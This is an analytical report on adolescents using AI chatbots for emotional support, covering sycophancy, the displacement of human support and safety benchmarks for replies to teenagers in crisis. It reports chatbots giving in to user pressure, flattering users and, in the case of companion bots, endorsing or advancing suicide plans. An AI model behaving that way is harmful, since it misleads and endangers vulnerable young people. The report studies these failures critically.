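Adolescents rated the friend-like chatbot higher than the other one on five-point scales of closeness (3.62 against 2.83), human-likeness (4.03 against 3.30) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). Its average helpfulness rating was also higher (4.29 against 3.88). The researchers conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful, because this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. But the gap was wider than for trust, so the adolescents may well have found the friend-like version more helpful.

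Adolescents who preferred the friend-like style were more stressed and anxious, and had worse family relationships, than those who preferred the machine-like style. They also had worse peer relationships than those who liked both. There was no clear difference in depression, which their parents reported. The researchers describe the friend-like style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. However, those who preferred it scored 51.3 on an anxiety scale where 50 is the average for young people, so their anxiety was close to average. The 35 or so who preferred the machine-like style scored 44.9, which means they were calmer than average.

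The study measured reactions to one short transcript that somebody else appeared to have written, so it can't show whether adolescents who chat with a friend-like program for months come to depend on it. The chatbots also differed in content as well as style. Only the machine-like one suggested that the classmates might have overlooked the student's ideas unintentionally. The friend-like one told the student "Your ideas matter so much" without having heard any of them.

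Normally, a teenager would talk to the classmates to find out whether they meant it. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, drew on consultations with specialists in child development, mental health and online safety. They argued that disagreement, embarrassment and rejection teach adolescents to revise their beliefs and repair friendships, and that a chatbot which validates everything could take away some of that practice. They also thought a chatbot could help a shy teenager rehearse a difficult conversation. This is expert opinion that long-term studies have not yet tested.

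### Warm without agreeing

Validation is a normal part of good support. Telling the boy that his nerves about the talk make sense is accurate and kind, and may make him more willing to hear advice. Training chatbots to stop validating feelings would be a mistake. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could also make chatbots seem less empathetic, and Pulipaka and colleagues point out that some tests count any acknowledgement of feelings as a failure.

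A reply could validate the boy's feelings without endorsing his plan:

> Feeling sick the night before a talk is horrible, and I can see why you want to stay home. I don't think saying you're ill will help, though, because you'd probably still have to give the talk. Shall we practise your first two sentences, or work out how to ask your teacher for a smaller audience?

Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots distort people's judgement by agreeing with them, not by sounding warm. In one, 804 people imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm or a machine-like style. Replies that took their side made them feel more in the right, while the style made no significant difference. So making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would probably not solve the problem.

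Current training methods make it hard to make a model warmer without also making it less accurate. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to be warmer, the models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Three models that the researchers trained on blunt, neutral replies did about as well as the originals or better, so extra training alone didn't cause the rise in errors. The five models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

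Pulipaka and colleagues show that newer models can be both accurate and warm with the right instructions. They scored agreement and warmth separately, using another 110 conversations to check whether the chatbot acknowledged what the user had shared, described it accurately and respected the user's choices. They then compared a standard instruction with one that stressed accuracy and one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

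| Model | Instruction | Too agreeable | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The combined instruction removed most of the excess agreement without making the replies colder, though the accuracy instruction reduced agreement more. The researchers adjusted the combined instruction's wording to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result shows that a chatbot doesn't need to flatter distressed users to be kind to them.

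### Long conversations and memory

A model calculates each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has told the boy that staying home is a good idea, its next reply will tend to agree with that in order to fit the conversation. He can also plead again with each new message. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the most common failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence, which happened in about a third of the conversations meant to provoke agreement.

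They report that 94% of failures came after the first reply. But four of the five replies in each conversation came after the first, so 80% of failures would have fallen there if they were spread evenly. Failures do seem to become more common later in a conversation, but the increase is smaller than it first appears. The conversations were also short, at five replies each, whereas some anxious users spend hours asking for reassurance.

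Evidence from much longer use comes mainly from people who came to harm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an analysis that found high rates of sycophantic messages in the chat logs of people who had suffered psychological harm. Because the analysis started with people who had come to harm, it can't show how common such conversations are or whether the sycophancy caused the harm.

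Some chatbots store notes about a user and add them to the text the model receives in later chats, which can carry a pattern from one chat to the next. A note that the boy "doesn't like being pushed about school" could lead the chatbot to stop suggesting that he go, but a note that he felt fine after his last talk could help it remind him of something true and encouraging. The effect depends on what the software stores and how the model uses it. The FIGS tests don't cover relationships that last over many sessions.

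People can feel increasingly understood by a chatbot that doesn't remember their earlier conversations. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 1,364 adults either used no AI or discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot. The software erased the history after each conversation. People with the agreeing chatbot felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral one.

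## Do chatbots replace human support or add to it?

Most young people who use chatbots for emotional support also get support from people, but they could still be confiding in friends less than before. Experiments test more directly whether chatbots replace human support, but nearly all of them involve adults. In one, adults who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw a little more of other people. In another, personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in AI and less willing to confide in a person.

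### Students who used both

The most detailed figures on young people come from OxWell, the 2025 survey of 24,132 English students. Okechukwu and colleagues took the 662 who had used AI for mental health support in the past year and grouped them by the most formal other help they had used in that time.

| Most formal other help | Students | Share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Health or social care services | 305 | 46.1% |
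| School, community, friends or family | About 248 | 37.5% |
| Other online sources only | About 57 | 8.6% |
| None | 52 | 7.9% |

Of the users, 92.1% also had some other help, though for about 57 of them it was all online. The other 52 used AI alone. They were about 1 in 13 users, or 1 in 464 students in the whole sample.

The true share of English teenagers who rely on AI alone could be several times higher than the OxWell survey suggests. If the Youth Endowment Fund is right that 25% use chatbots, and the same proportion of users rely on AI alone, that would be about 2% of all teenagers. Students also filled in the OxWell survey during the school day, so it missed anyone who was absent, including some who avoid school because they are anxious or isolated. A quarter of those who agreed to take part stopped before the question about AI.

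Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that, for most users, AI supplements other support rather than replacing it. That matches what the students ticked, but the chatbot could still have replaced some of their human support. Suppose a 16-year-old girl talked to her sister most evenings until Christmas, then began telling ChatGPT about her day instead. In May she ticks both AI and other support, so she counts as using the chatbot as a supplement. A boy who asked ChatGPT about his panic attacks, and went to his doctor because of the answer, also ticks both. Their answers are the same, even though the chatbot reduced her human support and increased his.

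The data on the 52 students are just as hard to interpret. A student who had nobody to talk to before using a chatbot hasn't replaced any human support with it. To measure how often chatbots replace human support, researchers need to know what each student would have done without the chatbot, and they can't learn that from a survey of the past year.

Of the 649 AI users who answered the question, 63.2% would have liked additional mental health support. The odds of wanting more were about twice as high among students who had ever harmed themselves (odds ratio 2.12) or often felt lonely (2.06). Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that AI may be meeting some of the need for support but not all of it. But they report the 63.2% figure only for AI users, and a student who sees a counsellor once a month might well want more support too. The AI users also tended to be lonelier and more distressed than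 other students, so they would probably have wanted more support whatever they had used.

### Young people with nobody else to ask

Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation surveyed Americans aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025. The results suggest a bigger role for AI as a substitute for human support. Most of those who had used AI for their mental health did so because they had nobody they trusted to confide in. About a third relied on it as their only source of support, according to the Jed Foundation.

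The American survey's figure of a third is about four times OxWell's 7.9%, but the two surveys seem to have counted different things. Shums Alikhan of Surgo Health, who led the American study, describes the third as people who used AI in place of professional care, in an interview with Hepburn in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?* A girl who talks to ChatGPT and her best friend, but not to a therapist, could therefore count as using AI as a substitute in the American survey and as a supplement in the English one. If OxWell had counted everyone who had used no health or social care services, its figure would have been 54%.

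Half of the users in the American survey felt neutral or negative about the support they got from AI, and one in three wished they had not used it. One user felt a little better afterwards but compared the support to "putting a band-aid on a giant gash". People who used AI instead of professional care were more likely to report neutral or negative experiences than those who used it before, after or alongside professional care.

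AI may work better for people who also see a therapist, but those who used it in place of care differed in other ways. Alikhan says they were two and a half times as likely not to have known that they could get professional help, and many lacked parental support, money or transport. Teenagers in that position have more reasons to be unhappy, regardless of what the chatbot writes.

The numbers are also small, since a third of the roughly 160 users is about 53 people. There may have been fewer users, because the Jed Foundation's announcement describes them as 12% of young people "reporting mental health struggles", not of the whole sample.

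Surgo's researchers also grouped the young people by how they used AI. They classed 9% as "emotionally entangled superusers", who turn to AI for connection when they lack support elsewhere. Those who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in this group, MindSite News reports. But more than 80% of the young people surveyed still named their parents as their main source of information, according to Alikhan.

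### Ways a chatbot could displace people or lead to them

A 17-year-old boy who finds out that his friends went to a concert without him might tell a chatbot about it and feel calmer. He may then say nothing to his mother, who won't know to ask how he is the following week. In RAND's November survey, nearly two-thirds of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one. He may also never ask his friends what happened, and so miss some practice at a kind of conversation he will need all his life. If he is becoming depressed, the chatbot could make his evenings tolerable for several months and so delay his first appointment with a doctor.

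The same chat could also lead him to seek support from people. The chatbot could play his friend while he practises a message saying he felt left out, and then encourage him to send it. It could explain how to book a session with the school counsellor, or help him write down what to tell a doctor. Whether the chat adds to his human support or reduces it depends on what he does the next day, and the chatbot often has no record of that.

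Referral is the easiest of these routes to measure, and it often doesn't happen. In the Surgo survey, 41% of those who had used AI for their mental health said it had not encouraged them to get professional help. Some of them may not have needed any, since a student nervous about an exam can usually manage without a therapist. The figure also doesn't show how many of the others followed the advice.

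RAND's November survey found that young people who have spoken to a doctor about their mental health are more likely than others to ask chatbots for advice. The medical news site AJMC reports an adjusted odds ratio of 1.89 and interprets the link as a sign that chatbots can work alongside formal care. But some of these young people may have seen a doctor because a chatbot suggested it, and others may have turned to a chatbot because their doctor had no time. Most of the link could also come from distressed people seeking help wherever they can.

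### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The largest experiment on loneliness and dependence is the four-week study of 981 adults by Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants, whose average age was 40, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice mode or a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics (such as how history shaped technology) or anything they chose.

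The assigned conditions made very little difference to loneliness. On a scale from 1 to 4, people with personal topics ended up about 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics, and people who used a voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed. The standard deviation at the start was 0.77, so these effects are around a twentieth of a standard deviation or less. Personal conversations also led to slightly less emotional dependence on the chatbot, by 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. (Emotional dependence here means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it.)

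Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the study's randomisation did not cover how long people chatted, so it can't show that longer use caused these differences. A break-up, for example, could make someone both chat for longer and feel lonelier. Participants also used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes, so the results can't show what happens to a teenager who chats for three hours a night.

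ChatGPT often encouraged these users to connect with other people. In the text version, an average of 23% of its messages reminded the user of the value of human connection and 15% suggested a social activity, as classified by another language model. The study did not test whether these messages had any effect.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same 981 people, found a clearer change in whom they would want to confide in. Before and after the four weeks, participants were asked whether they would discuss personal issues with AI, a person or both.

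| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before and after | Would choose a person: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Personal conversations raised willingness to confide in AI by about 13 percentage points and lowered willingness to confide in a person by about 9, compared with the changes in the group that had impersonal conversations. Because topics were assigned at random, the personal conversations probably caused most of these differences.

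But these are preferences, and Shi and colleagues did not check whom people actually talked to. Nearly three-quarters of those with personal topics would still choose a person. The researchers also analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding those who missed too many sessions, used the chatbot too little or skipped surveys. People who disliked talking to ChatGPT were probably more likely to drop out, so the shift might have been smaller among everyone who enrolled.

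### A chatbot or a stranger

University of British Columbia researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three activities for two weeks: texting another new student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop in loneliness at around 9%.

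The other student had advantages that don't depend on the quality of the messages. He or she was also new, may have been glad of the company and could become a friend to have lunch with. A lonely student who texts a chatbot instead of a classmate misses out on those advantages. But this study gives no reason to think that the chatbot makes loneliness worse for a student who would otherwise write in a diary.

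In a trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Overall, the two groups did not differ in loneliness or in their relationships with people, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Longer use may matter more, since *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. However, this link could also arise if people whose social lives are shrinking for other reasons are more likely to keep using a companion.

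Shi and colleagues tested the effects of a single conversation in two experiments. Adults recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with a chatbot or a human stranger. Most chose the chatbot. The researchers then assigned them, mostly at random, to text with one or the other for five minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. The researchers instructed both the chatbot and the stranger to be supportive and empathetic.

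People who chose the chatbot and got it rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a stranger. People who wanted a person but got the chatbot mostly did not rate it more highly, although a language model judged the chatbot's replies to be equally empathetic in both groups. Much of AI's advantage seems to come from people's own preference for it, which limits what we can conclude from earlier studies in which people preferred AI's sympathetic messages.

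After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues emphasise that contact with AI leads to more use of AI. More hopefully, the numbers of people in each group suggest that talking to a stranger changed preferences more. About 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the stranger group had chosen AI beforehand, so the chatbot raised the preference for AI by only about 2 points, while five minutes with a stranger lowered it by about 17. These figures are rough, because some people may have asked for the kind of partner they had not just had, and more people dropped out of the human group because of technical problems.

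The stranger was also much less judgmental than participants had expected (an effect size of 1.02). Many young people like chatbots because chatbots don't judge them, but a teenager who takes every embarrassing subject to a chatbot has fewer chances to learn that people are less judgmental than she expects.

A chatbot could also make people seem less appealing by comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report that a chatbot that agreed with its users made contact with people feel more effortful and less satisfying.

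### Two weeks without AI

While the studies described so far gave people a chatbot, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took AI away from people who already used it. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for two weeks and 319 to give it up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices.

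The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. This effect is small. About 54% of the people who stopped for two weeks would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The two-week group also reported meeting people in person more often (0.18) and having more social support (0.10). Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not clearly change.

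Two weeks after the experiment ended, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Only 442 of the 625 people answered the follow-up survey, so we can't yet conclude that the effect grows with time.

Few of these people had been using AI for comfort. Productivity was the most common use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think AI may replace small requests for help, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas, and that the contact around those requests makes people less lonely. In written answers, 7.7% of the two-week group described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or paid closer attention in conversations, and 42.3% noticed little or no change.

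If this explanation is right, surveys about emotional support miss some of the human support that chatbots replace. A girl who asks ChatGPT to explain her chemistry homework would not count as using it for support. But she has lost some support if she used to ring a friend about chemistry and they ended up talking about other things.

The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, so they may have expected to become more sociable or made a special effort to be. They also reported their own loneliness and social contact. More of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%) dropped out before the main experiment's final survey, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Adolescents might also respond differently, because most spend their days around other people at school whether or not they use AI.

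### Therapists, and what happens when a chatbot disappears

Some adults report seeing therapists less since they started using AI. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 in October 2025. Of these, 511 used AI for mental health support at least weekly and had seen a mental health professional at some point.

| Group | Saw professionals less | About the same | More |
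|---|---|---|---|
| All 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Aged 18 to 29 (162) | 26.5% | 56.8% | 16.7% |
| In therapy now (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In therapy only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Twice as many people reported seeing professionals less often as reported seeing them more often, which fits the idea that AI displaces some therapy. But people also stop seeing a therapist when they get better, run out of money or finish a fixed course of treatment. People in therapy now are more likely to report seeing professionals more often, but that group leaves out everyone who has quit, including anyone who quit because of AI. The survey can't show whether AI led heavy users to see professionals less, which matters because they were also more likely than others to have thought about suicide in the past year.

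Ash, a chatbot built for emotional support by Slingshot AI, left the British market in January 2026 because of uncertainty about how regulators would treat it. If people had been using Ash in place of human help, some might be expected to return to that help once it was gone.

In *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) asked former users where they had sought support since Ash was withdrawn. General-purpose AI such as ChatGPT was the most common main source, named by 27.1%. Another 26.0% had not sought any support, 16.4% relied mainly on friends, family or a partner, 8.1% on a private therapist and 4.9% on the National Health Service. When people could name several sources, 33.7% included friends, family or a partner.

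Most of those who switched to general-purpose AI did so because it was instantly available (78.3%) and cheap or free (73.9%). Only 18.5% chose it because it felt more helpful than the alternatives. One former user, who had found no replacement, described "bottling things up as I have no one to talk to". For people like that, Ash was probably not replacing human support they could otherwise have had. But the survey did not establish how much human support people had before they started using Ash, so it can't show whether the app displaced any.

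The survey also probably overstates how much people missed Ash. Only 393 (5.3%) of the 7,415 former users the company invited replied, and they had used the app much more than those who didn't (a median of 10 sessions against 2). All respondents were adults, and only 44 gave their age as 18 to 24. Four of the five researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which has an interest in showing that losing its product left people worse off.

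These results are compatible with the experiment in which people gave up AI and spent more time with others. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who mostly used chatbots for work, blocked nearly every popular chatbot, and paid participants to stay off them. Ash's users had been looking for support, and when their app closed they could open ChatGPT within a minute.

The people who sought no support after Ash closed reported the worst wellbeing. Of the 88 who answered the wellbeing question, 57% had felt worse than usual over the past month, compared with 37% of the other respondents. Losing the app may have hurt them, or they may have felt too low to look for anything else.

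## How do chatbots respond when a young person is in danger?

General-purpose chatbots now usually recognise when someone writes plainly about wanting to die, and most point to help. They do much worse when a young person only hints at it or turns down help, and AI companions do worse still. Almost all of this evidence comes from researchers, or other language models, posing as people in trouble. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of the American helpline Crisis Text Line, found no study that had followed young people over time to see whether chatbot use raises or lowers their risk of suicide.

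### What a good reply contains

When a young person mentions suicidal thoughts, clinicians first try to find out how serious and immediate the danger is. They connect those at high risk with emergency services, give crisis contacts and encourage the young person to tell a parent or another trusted adult. They may also help write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways to cope, people to turn to and ways to keep dangerous things out of reach.

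Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her exams went badly and that everyone would be better off without her. She hasn't mentioned suicide. A good reply might be:

> I'm so sorry it feels that way. When you say people would be better off without you, are you thinking about killing yourself? You can tell me plainly. If you might act on it tonight, please call emergency services now, or wake someone you trust. Is anyone at home with you?

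Some adults avoid asking young people directly about suicide because they fear planting the idea. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* (Campbell, Babb and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that talking to young people about suicide doesn't make an attempt more likely. If a chatbot asks a girl whether she is thinking about suicide and she says yes, it should name a service she can reach (988 by call or text in the United States, Childline on 0800 1111 in Britain), help her choose a person to tell, and keep talking while she contacts them. "Tell your parents" could be bad advice if she is afraid of her father, so the chatbot has to ask who is safe.

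The same steps apply to other dangers. If someone has recently self-harmed, a chatbot should ask about the injury and about suicidal thoughts. In a medical emergency, it should say where to go and how soon. If someone may have an eating disorder, it should refuse to help with extreme dieting, ask what they have been eating and suggest a doctor. In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, two chatbots gave fictional teenagers friendly lists of advice and discouraged rapid weight loss, but didn't ask for more information. A girl who has stopped eating lunch could therefore get much the same list as one who wants to eat more vegetables.

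The evidence behind this standard is limited. Zuromski and colleagues report that text-based crisis services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but that there isn't enough evidence to tell whether they reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Tests of chatbots therefore measure how closely responses match what clinicians recommend, and can't show how many lives a better score would save.

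### Tests from 2025 and earlier

The earliest tests are out of date. In spring 2023, Campbell and colleagues asked three chatbots about a suicidal friend, which is how some teenagers ask about themselves. Only Bing Chat mentioned the 988 crisis line, and none addressed how dangerous the situation was. A year later, newer versions gave fuller answers and mentioned 988 more often.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, a researcher posing as an adolescent had three conversations with each of 25 chatbots, one about suicidal thoughts, one about sexual assault and one about substance use. Two paediatricians graded the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

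| Result, first half of 2025 | General assistants (30 conversations) | Companions (45 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for more help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |
| Top marks for empathy | 93.3% | 42.2% |

The companions were not better at empathy, although their makers market them as empathetic. Clark found a similar gap using three fictional teenagers who made six harmful proposals to each of ten bots. The two companions endorsed 58% of the proposals, and the eight therapy bots endorsed 25%. All ten bots responded to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's suicide plan when she described it with a euphemism.

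Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude with teen accounts. It describes "missed breadcrumbs", clear signs of a crisis that the chatbots missed, often because they were distracted by a medical explanation or a side issue. According to Futurism's *Fundamentally Unsafe*, the chatbots did better in short exchanges that mentioned suicide or self-harm explicitly.

### General-purpose models from 2026

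*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed test of recent models. Twelve clinicians helped to design it, and its 106 scenarios cover suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, abuse, medicines and dependence on the chatbot. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 for up to 20 exchanges, and another, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the 32,555 conversations against 22 criteria. In about half of the conversations, the chatbot was also told that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first and encourage support from other people.

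The table gives failure rates for some of the 18 configurations tested. "Acute danger" covers harm to the teenager or others. Failures under "medical limits" include diagnosing, advising on medicines and not sending someone to urgent care.

| Model | Acute danger: plain, with instruction | Medical limits: plain, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 15.4%, 12.7% | 8.8%, 7.7% |
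| Muse Spark 1.3, highest effort (Meta) | 25.6%, 11.3% | 13.9%, 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 26.5%, 10.5% | 44.3%, 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 31.4%, 27.2% | 41.1%, 37.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 44.4%, 26.7% | 39.2%, 19.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 52.6%, 30.2% | 70.8%, 43.6% |

These rates are high partly because of how the researchers counted. Each scenario had about nine versions, varying in how much the teenager revealed and how they reacted, and a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed it in any version. A chatbot with a 6% chance of failing each version independently would have a failure rate of about 43%, the same as the overall figure without the instruction. When Mock and colleagues compared single versions in which the teenager accepted or declined help, failure rates were 20% to 24% without the instruction and about 13% with it.

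The instruction cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but didn't make the chatbots better at noticing hints. They failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases with or without it. After self-harm, they failed to check for injury and suicidal intent in about 75% of cases. (These two criteria allowed no half marks, so a reply that asked about the wound but not about suicide would presumably fail.)

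Even when a chatbot identified a risk, its reply often failed. Nine of the chatbots save the reasoning they generate before replying, so the researchers compared that reasoning with the replies. When the reasoning didn't identify the risk, 66% of replies failed. When it identified the risk but didn't include every step needed, 58% failed. When it included all the steps, 14% failed. In some cases, the reasoning identified the risk but left out or postponed a step, almost always because the teenager had already refused help.

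Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models in *DistressBench*. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and in roughly 29% of them the user was a minor. Three language models graded the replies. Muse Spark 1.2 did best, meeting 88.4% of the weighted criteria. The median model met 71.4% overall, scoring 94.5% on avoiding harmful content, 70.3% on pointing to practical help and only 46.0% on calming the situation.

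In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinician had asked for. Most of these conversations still offered some route to a person, but about 5.5% offered none, or roughly 2% of all conversations where the model fully recognised the crisis. *K-Bench* (2026) also found that leading models assess risk consistently, while weaker ones fail to explore it.

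All these grades depend on judgement. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians who rated the same conversations often disagreed, for instance about when questions about risk start to introduce new worries. SAFE-Teen also tested the models through the interface for software developers, not through the apps that teenagers mostly use.

### AI companions in 2026

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared the public versions of companion and general-purpose chatbots. The researchers, from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six suicidal people, two of them teenagers. In each 20-exchange conversation, the person either had suicidal thoughts or was already planning suicide. GPT-5.4 flagged harmful behaviours by the chatbots, such as agreeing that a situation is hopeless, discouraging contact with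 people or taking the place of professional care.

| Chatbot, May to July 2026 | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85.0% to 92.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

With the teenagers who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, companions averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation, while general-purpose chatbots averaged 4.2. The companions also got worse as the danger grew. In 70.8% of conversations with a person who was planning suicide, companions made suicide seem normal or admirable, moved the plan forward or gave dangerous information.

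Grok 4.3 did about as badly as the companion chatbots, so a general-purpose chatbot isn't necessarily safe. It recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them.

There is reason for some caution about the exact percentages. One of the Character.AI characters was designed to be a bully, though the "best friend" did almost as badly. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours, but a model from OpenAI graded the conversations, and OpenAI also makes one of the best-scoring chatbots. These problems are less likely to explain a gap this large, especially since paediatricians found one in the same direction in 2025.

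### One question or a long conversation

A chatbot can respond well to single test questions and still miss signs of danger in a long conversation with a teenager. Test questions usually state the danger outright, while teenagers tend to be indirect and to reveal things gradually. For example, a boy might mention in his first message that he has given away his guitar, in his sixth that he isn't sleeping, and in his twelfth that none of it will matter after Friday. Each message could be harmless by itself, so the chatbot has to connect them to recognise the danger.

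A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to fail. If a chatbot had a 2% chance of a serious mistake in each reply, independently of the others, it would have a 33% chance of making at least one in 20 replies. Failures can also become more common when the user pushes back. In SAFE-Teen, when chatbots were not given the teen instruction, failures on diagnosis, medicines and drug use rose by about 10 to 12 percentage points after the teenager objected to a limit. In one conversation, a 16-year-old with nightmares about being hit by an aunt kept asking whether it was PTSD and complained of being sent away. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined several times, then answered that PTSD was likely. Giving in like this resembles the sycophancy that other tests find in long conversations.

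In DistressBench, chatbots scored an average of 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations. But the two sets contain different situations, and nearly all the conversations had only three user messages. Graders also scored only the last reply, so a helpline number in the second reply didn't count. Rein and colleagues separately published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges in which people tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite misbehave, and 18 ended with at least one violation. This shows that persistent attempts can lead to violations, but most teenagers aren't trying to make a chatbot misbehave.

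A longer conversation can also help by giving the chatbot more information. In SAFE-Teen, chatbots treated warning signs as a safety concern in their saved reasoning 69% of the time in the opening exchange and 89% after the teenager had fully disclosed them.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August 2025. Its *Helping people when they need it most* sets out work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations and across separate chats. In 2026 the company still described recognising risk that only becomes clear over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge".

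### When the danger is physical

False reassurance about a physical symptom can also be dangerous, because some conditions, such as testicular torsion, need treatment within hours. For example, a 13-year-old girl who has been vomiting since morning might ask a chatbot whether she has a stomach bug. She probably does, but if she has also been very thirsty and urinating a lot for two weeks, she may have undiagnosed diabetes that has become an emergency, and she needs to go to hospital that night. She has no reason to mention the thirst unless the chatbot asks about other symptoms.

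In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers who ask a chatbot the same question, 995 have something that will pass and five need urgent care. A chatbot that reassures everyone is right 99.5% of the time but misses all five emergencies. One that sends everyone to hospital catches all five, but it frightens the other 995 and crowds the waiting room. A chatbot that asks about thirst, the site of any pain and whether the teenager can keep water down would do better than either. A test therefore has to report both how many emergencies a chatbot catches and how many false alarms it raises, because overall accuracy doesn't show either number.

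There is much less evidence on missed medical emergencies than on suicide. SAFE-Teen has a criterion for urgent medical needs, but the "medical limits" column above combines it with five others, so the column doesn't measure missed emergencies separately. Many AI users in the AXA Health survey had put off seeing a professional because AI reassured them, but that doesn't measure missed emergencies either.

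Advice about medicines can be just as dangerous. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a Chinese woman who died in 2026 have sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

### How many users are at risk

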